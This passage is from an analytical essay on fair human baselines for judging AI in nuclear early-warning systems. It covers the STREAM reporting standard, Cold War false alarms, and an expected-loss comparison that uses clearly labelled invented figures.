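| The people | How many there were, and their qualifications | How the testers recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Their results | A suitable summary statistic, such as an average score | The uncertainty, the reason for choosing that statistic, and any differences from the AI's test |
| The conditions | Time allowed, and tools such as internet access | How the testers motivated people, and how long they actually took |

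A company that has no human baseline should explain why one would be infeasible or uninformative, and offer some other comparison.

The best human record in nuclear warning does not meet this standard's minimum. NORAD's counts for 1977 to 1983 show no missile attack conferences in 999 evaluated alarms, but they omit the number of officers, their experience, and the time and tools they had for each alarm. A version of STREAM for warning centres would also have to require reports to state whether people worked alone or as a crew, and to give separate rates for false alarms and missed attacks.

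STREAM is a reporting standard, so a company could meet every item with a badly chosen baseline if it described that baseline honestly. McCaslin and colleagues point out that unmotivated or poorly equipped participants make the human score too low, which can exaggerate the risk from the model. That applies to a test of biological knowledge, but in a test of missile warning, a low human score would make the AI look safer, and a developer hoping to sell the program would have little reason to fix the baseline.

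After helping to write STREAM, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti graded three companies' reports in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all dated from spring 2025. Of 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were at best partly met, and seven were not met by any. Each report did considerably worse on its own. For the test it documented best, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the Claude report 11 of 23 and the Gemini report 5 of 19. None of the reports specified what results would have changed the company's conclusion about risk.

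The companies wrote their reports before STREAM existed, and Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. The grading involved judgement, although the team invited the companies to object. The models are long out of date, so the grades don't show what companies report now.

The Gemini report did worst on human baselines. It compared the model only with earlier Gemini models and gave no human scores. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. But on the practical virology test, the experts had to find every correct answer to each question, while Gemini only had to pick one, so the comparison favoured Gemini.

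## One record, opposite verdicts: a worked comparison

Writers who want people to keep control of nuclear warnings and writers who want more automation often cite the same few near misses. They reach opposite conclusions partly because they compare AI with different people, or with the same people under different conditions.

### The baselines behind the published arguments

Michael O'Hanlon's *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, published by Brookings, uses three Cold War crises to argue for human judgement. In October 1962, almost all of President Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes on Soviet forces in Cuba, but he chose a naval quarantine and quiet diplomacy. In September 1983, Petrov rejected the satellite warning. Later that autumn, during the NATO exercise Able Archer, Soviet forces readied real warheads after observing NATO's dummy ones, and American general Leonard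 Perroots advised against responding in kind. O'Hanlon thinks an AI trained on the doctrine of the day might have started a nuclear war in all three cases.

This argument is most convincing for crises that planners didn't foresee. O'Hanlon attributes Kennedy's caution to his combat experience in the Second World War and to the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba the year before. A program trained only on doctrine would have had no such experience.

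But O'Hanlon compares the best person available with an obedient machine. Kennedy's advisers were people too, and if they were the baseline, people would have failed in 1962. O'Hanlon also concedes that a different officer in Petrov's place would probably have drawn the wrong conclusion. It is also unclear what an obedient machine would have done in 1983. O'Hanlon believes Soviet doctrine probably required immediate retaliation. But if Pavel Podvig is right that Soviet plans called for waiting until warheads had exploded, a program that followed those plans would have waited too.

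Perroots is a doubtful example of good judgement. O'Hanlon calls the general "savvy" for realising what was going on. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) quotes a declassified report in which a presidential advisory board says that Perroots acted "in ignorance" and calls the decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Even if the board is correct, the decision may have been right, but it would be poor evidence that people understand such situations.

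Kennedy also had almost two weeks to decide. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out that many of the most dangerous American options came up in the first frantic days of the crisis, before officials had time to discard them. A president with ten minutes might have to choose among such options, so Kennedy's performance is a poor baseline for judging a missile warning.

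Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, made a different argument in Project Syndicate in 2023. In Parke's view, people averted disaster by trusting their own judgement over their machines, and AI makes it less likely that anyone will stop the next launch. AI's reasoning is hard to follow, and Parke cites the psychologist John Hawley's finding that people are very poor at supervising automated systems. This argument holds even if AI judges alarms at least as well as people do, as long as officers check a modern AI less well than Petrov checked a new and unreliable satellite system.

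Parke, however, uses a successful rescue as the human baseline. Parke writes that an immediate report from Petrov would "surely" have triggered retaliation, a claim Podvig disputes. The Irregular Warfare Center similarly describes human judgement as what separated a computer error from a nuclear exchange, and leaves out the command levels above Petrov.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, doubts that the human in the loop will usually resemble Petrov, and gives a recent example. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship after an analyst, writing an intelligence report with the help of AI, misidentified its cargo as components for a nuclear weapons program. Military planes were already in the air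 when someone discovered the mistake.

Both sides can cite this incident, since it may have been an AI error that people caught or a human error that AI made more convincing. Keating quotes Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer: "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers." The story rests on four anonymous sources (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026), and the public doesn't know how the analyst used AI or how the error came to light. Even with those details, we would need to know how often analysts make such mistakes without AI to judge whether AI makes them more likely.

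The case for automation compares AI with people at their worst. *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* (Rautenbach, 2022) suggests that AI could assess far more intelligence than an analyst can, without anger, fear or prejudice. These advantages would matter most in a crisis, when people are under the most strain. *Mending the “Broken Arrow”* (Kahn, 2022) describes a similar hope that AI will reduce human error and take over repetitive work, where tired people make mistakes.

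This comparison sets a frightened or exhausted person against an AI that works as intended. Both writers know that the AI might not. Rautenbach warns that AI can learn its trainers' biases, and that engineers would have to use simulated data for newer missiles with few recorded launches. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current AI could amplify people's blind spots and overwhelm them with information. An AI's report can also frighten the person who reads it, even if the AI itself feels nothing.

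Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, go much further than most advocates of automation. They argue that new weapons are leaving the president too little time to respond, since a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive in six minutes. They suggest the United States may need a system in which the president approves responses in advance and an AI detects an attack, selects one of those responses and directs it. People's skill at rejecting false alarms doesn't help against a real attack if they can't respond in time.

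Lowther and McGiffin's human baseline is therefore a president who fails to act, while Parke's is an officer who wisely refuses to. Lowther and McGiffin admit that AI's failures are "numerous" and say they care more about solving the time problem than about building this particular system. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the United States should not pursue a dead hand.

Sankaran draws another lesson from the rescues, proposing an AI that would look for evidence that an alarm is false, doing deliberately what Petrov did by instinct. This could help a leader whose role, as the physicist Richard Garwin describes it, is otherwise just to endorse what the sensors report. But Sankaran would train the program on past false alerts. If the training data included no real attacks, the program could get a perfect score by rejecting every alarm.

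### One AI against three baselines

Suppose an AI that assesses alarms treats one false alarm in 1,000 as real and misses 2% of simulated attacks. Both figures are invented and stay the same in all the comparisons below.

The first baseline is the famous rescues. Five of the six near misses described earlier were false alarms, and people rejected all five. The AI looks worse by comparison because it makes one error in 1,000. But even if the five alarms had been a random sample, zero errors in five would be compatible with a human error rate as high as 45%.

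The second baseline is NORAD's log for 1977 to 1983, in which none of the 999 evaluated alarms led to a missile attack conference. The AI would average about one error in 999 alarms, but have a 37% chance of making none. The log is compatible with any failure rate up to 0.3%, so we can't determine from it whether the AI is better or worse.

The third baseline includes alarms that people caused. Documents from 1979 and 1980 describe at least three, which came from tests on live computers, a wrongly set switch and suspect equipment that NORAD left connected. If we count these as human errors and assume NORAD's log includes all three, people made three errors in 999 alarms.

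| Baseline | People's errors | AI's error rate (invented) | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five famous false alarms | 0 of 5 | 1 in 1,000 | People are safer |
| NORAD log, 1977–83 | 0 of 999 | 1 in 1,000 | No clear difference |
| The log, counting alarms that people caused | 3 of 999 | 1 in 1,000 | AI is three times as safe |

The third verdict is wrong for this AI because the AI only assesses alarms. People would still run tests, set switches and decide which equipment to leave connected, so the same three alarms would occur and the AI would have to judge them. The alarms should therefore be counted for both the humans and the AI, so the second verdict applies. A different program that kept test data off the live screens would deserve credit for preventing such alarms.

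Even the second comparison isn't quite fair. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that existing warning systems are already semi-automated, and the log records how people, machines and checks performed together. The AI's error rate is for the AI alone, and the log can't show how many of the AI's mistakes the other checks would catch.

### The expected loss from an alarm

So far the comparison has ignored missed attacks and the cost of each kind of error. Let π be the chance that an alarm comes from a real attack, before anyone has assessed it. Let α be the share of false alarms that the assessor accepts, and β the share of real attacks that it misses. If *F* is the cost of acting on a false alarm and *M* the cost of missing an attack, then

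expected loss per alarm = (1 − π)·α·*F* + π·β·*M*.

The first part is the expected loss from false alarms and the second is the expected loss from missed attacks. Suppose again that acting on a false alarm is 99 times as bad as missing an attack, so *F* is 99 and *M* is 1. The AI has the same error rates as before. People accept 0.05% of false alarms, half the AI's rate and well within the limit from the log. Nobody has measured how many attacks they would miss, so the table includes results for both 5% and 50%.

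All the figures are invented, and the losses are per 1,000 alarms. The last column is for a rule that rejects every alarm.

| Situation | People | AI | Reject every alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet: 1 alarm in 100,000 is real, people miss 5% of attacks | 49.5 | 99.0 | 0.01 |
| Quiet: the same, but people miss 50% | 49.5 | 99.0 | 0.01 |
| Crisis: 1 alarm in 10 is real, people miss 5% | 49.6 | 91.1 | 100 |
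| Crisis: the same, but people miss 50% | 94.6 | 91.1 | 100 |
| Crisis: people miss 5% but accept 0.5% of false alarms | 450.5 | 91.1 | 100 |

In quiet times, attacks are so rare that almost all the loss comes from false alarms, and it hardly matters whether people miss 5% or 50% of attacks. People do better than the AI in this example only because they accept half as many false alarms, and the NORAD log can't show whether real officers would do the same.

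Rejecting every alarm does thousands of times better than either. This is an argument against launching on warning in quiet times, whoever assesses the alarms. A country that rejected every alarm could still retaliate after the first explosions if its submarines survived.

In a crisis, an alarm is more likely to be real, so missed attacks matter more. If people miss 5% of attacks, the AI does better only when more than 62% of alarms are real. If people miss half, it does better when more than about 9% of alarms are real. The result can therefore depend on β, which has not been measured. Even in a severe crisis, probably far fewer than one alarm in ten is real, but nobody knows the true figure.

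A crisis can also change α, because NORAD's rules required less evidence from sensors during one. In the last row, people accept ten times as many false alarms as in quiet times, so the AI looks much safer. But this assumes that the AI's designers didn't give it the same rules and that it works as well with crisis data as with test data.

The formula also clarifies Lowther and McGiffin's argument. If a missile arrives too quickly for people to respond, they miss every such attack, but they also can't launch by mistake. The last column of the table shows this case, where this AI beats them only if more than about one alarm in 11 is real. An automated response to fast missiles would need a much lower false-alarm rate than this AI has, or a much better reason to expect an attack.

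Lowther and McGiffin could reply that π isn't fixed. They want rivals to believe that the United States will always be able to respond, because that belief deters attacks. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, also argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. If so, automation could make an attack less likely, as well as change how often the system misjudges an alarm. It could also make an attack more likely if a frightened rival automated its own response or decided to strike first. A full comparison needs a separate π for each arrangement, and we can't estimate either value from past false alarms.

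*M* depends on a country's forces. Lowther and McGiffin discuss, among other alternatives, building missiles that can survive a first strike, for example by moving them on roads and railways. This would make waiting less dangerous. It could also reduce the temptation to automate, since *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* concludes that states confident they can retaliate are less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways.

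*F* depends on what the AI is allowed to do. If accepting an alarm only brings senior officers into a conference, a mistake usually wastes a few minutes of their time, though in June 1980 a conference also set off preparations for war. If accepting an alarm launches missiles, a mistake could start a nuclear war. A program might therefore be a sensible way to sort alarms but a terrible way to authorise a launch, even if its error rates are the same in both roles.

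People needn't agree about any of these values if an arrangement with AI both accepts fewer false alarms and misses fewer attacks. Its expected loss is then lower whatever π, *F* and *M* are, as long as the AI doesn't change them. Developers who want to persuade sceptics should aim for such an arrangement.

### Choices that favour one side

A comparison can be unfair even if all its figures are correct. The table lists eight ways this can happen and how to correct each one.

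| Choice | Favours | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Compare an AI's laboratory score with tired people on duty | AI | Test both under working conditions, including missing and faulty data |
| Take away people's telephones, colleagues or second sensors | AI | Give each side what it would have on duty |
| Report that an AI has never failed, when it has had little chance to | AI | Report the number of hard trials and the upper limit on the error rate |
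| Count alarms caused by testers or managers against warning officers | AI | Credit the AI only with preventing errors that it would actually prevent |
| Count only the famous rescues | People | Use every alarm from a fixed period, or a random sample |
| Let the computers of 1980 stand for modern AI | People | Test the current program with the data it would really receive |
| Credit an individual for what the procedure required | People | Credit the whole arrangement, and ask what would remain of it with the AI |
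| Require an AI never to fail, without asking the same of people | People | Apply the same error limits to both |

Laboratory scores can be misleading because small changes in the data may make a program fail. Rautenbach describes a system that reliably won Atari games until researchers added one or two random pixels to the screen. That system is long out of date, and modern ones may perform much better, but the only way to find out is to test them on data of the quality a warning centre gets.

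Old hardware causes the opposite problem. The chip that failed in June 1980 didn't assess evidence, so its failure can't show how well a modern AI would assess it. But a modern AI could still receive false data. Lin thinks an AI combining all early-warning data would almost certainly have believed the simulated attack of November 1979, because a realistic simulation would include everything the sensors would report in a real attack. That is plausible if the AI received only the data that reached NORAD's screens, but less plausible if it also had the direct sensor data that exposed the error.

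The demand for perfection comes from a reasonable concern. In a debate covered by Breaking Defense (2025), the defence analyst Paul Scharre said that nuclear command needs "zero tolerance for failures" and that AI isn't nearly reliable enough. He pointed out that self-driving cars still make occasional lethal mistakes, even though they have far more real data to learn from than a nuclear warning system could have. This is a good reason to set a very strict limit, but the existing system has failed too, at least to the point of starting bomber engines because of a broken chip. Requiring perfection from AI but only good performance from people decides the comparison before anyone runs a test.

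### What to decide before seeing the results

Researchers who already have the results can usually find a baseline that favours the side they prefer, and hindsight makes this easier. Johnson (2022), in *Counterfactual thinking & nuclear risk in the digital age*, points out that people tend to see the future as open but the past as almost inevitable. Someone in 1913 would have judged the chance of avoiding the First World War very differently from someone today.

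Researchers can limit these biases by publishing their choices in advance, or by depositing them with an independent reviewer if they are secret. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for new safety reviews in every country with nuclear weapons, and such a review could include this step. Before the test, researchers should do the following:

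1. State exactly what the AI would do, and what would happen each time it accepted an alarm.
2. Describe the existing arrangement, including its crews, sensors, software and telephone calls. Use this as the counterfactual baseline.
3. Plan to give the same alarms to the existing arrangement, to that arrangement with the AI added, and to the AI alone.
4. Ask outsiders to prepare the alarms. Include unfamiliar faults, mistakes by testers, simulated attacks and crisis conditions. Set the number of trials by the error rate to be ruled out.
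5. Define a wrongly accepted alarm and a missed attack, and have people score the answers without knowing who or what gave them.
6. Choose plausible ranges for π, *F* and *M*, and calculate the expected loss across all of them. If the better arrangement changes within those ranges, report the result as undecided.
7. Say which result would stop the AI from entering service. If it does enter service, keep the old arrangement in working order so that crews can switch the AI off, and repeat the test whenever the program changes.
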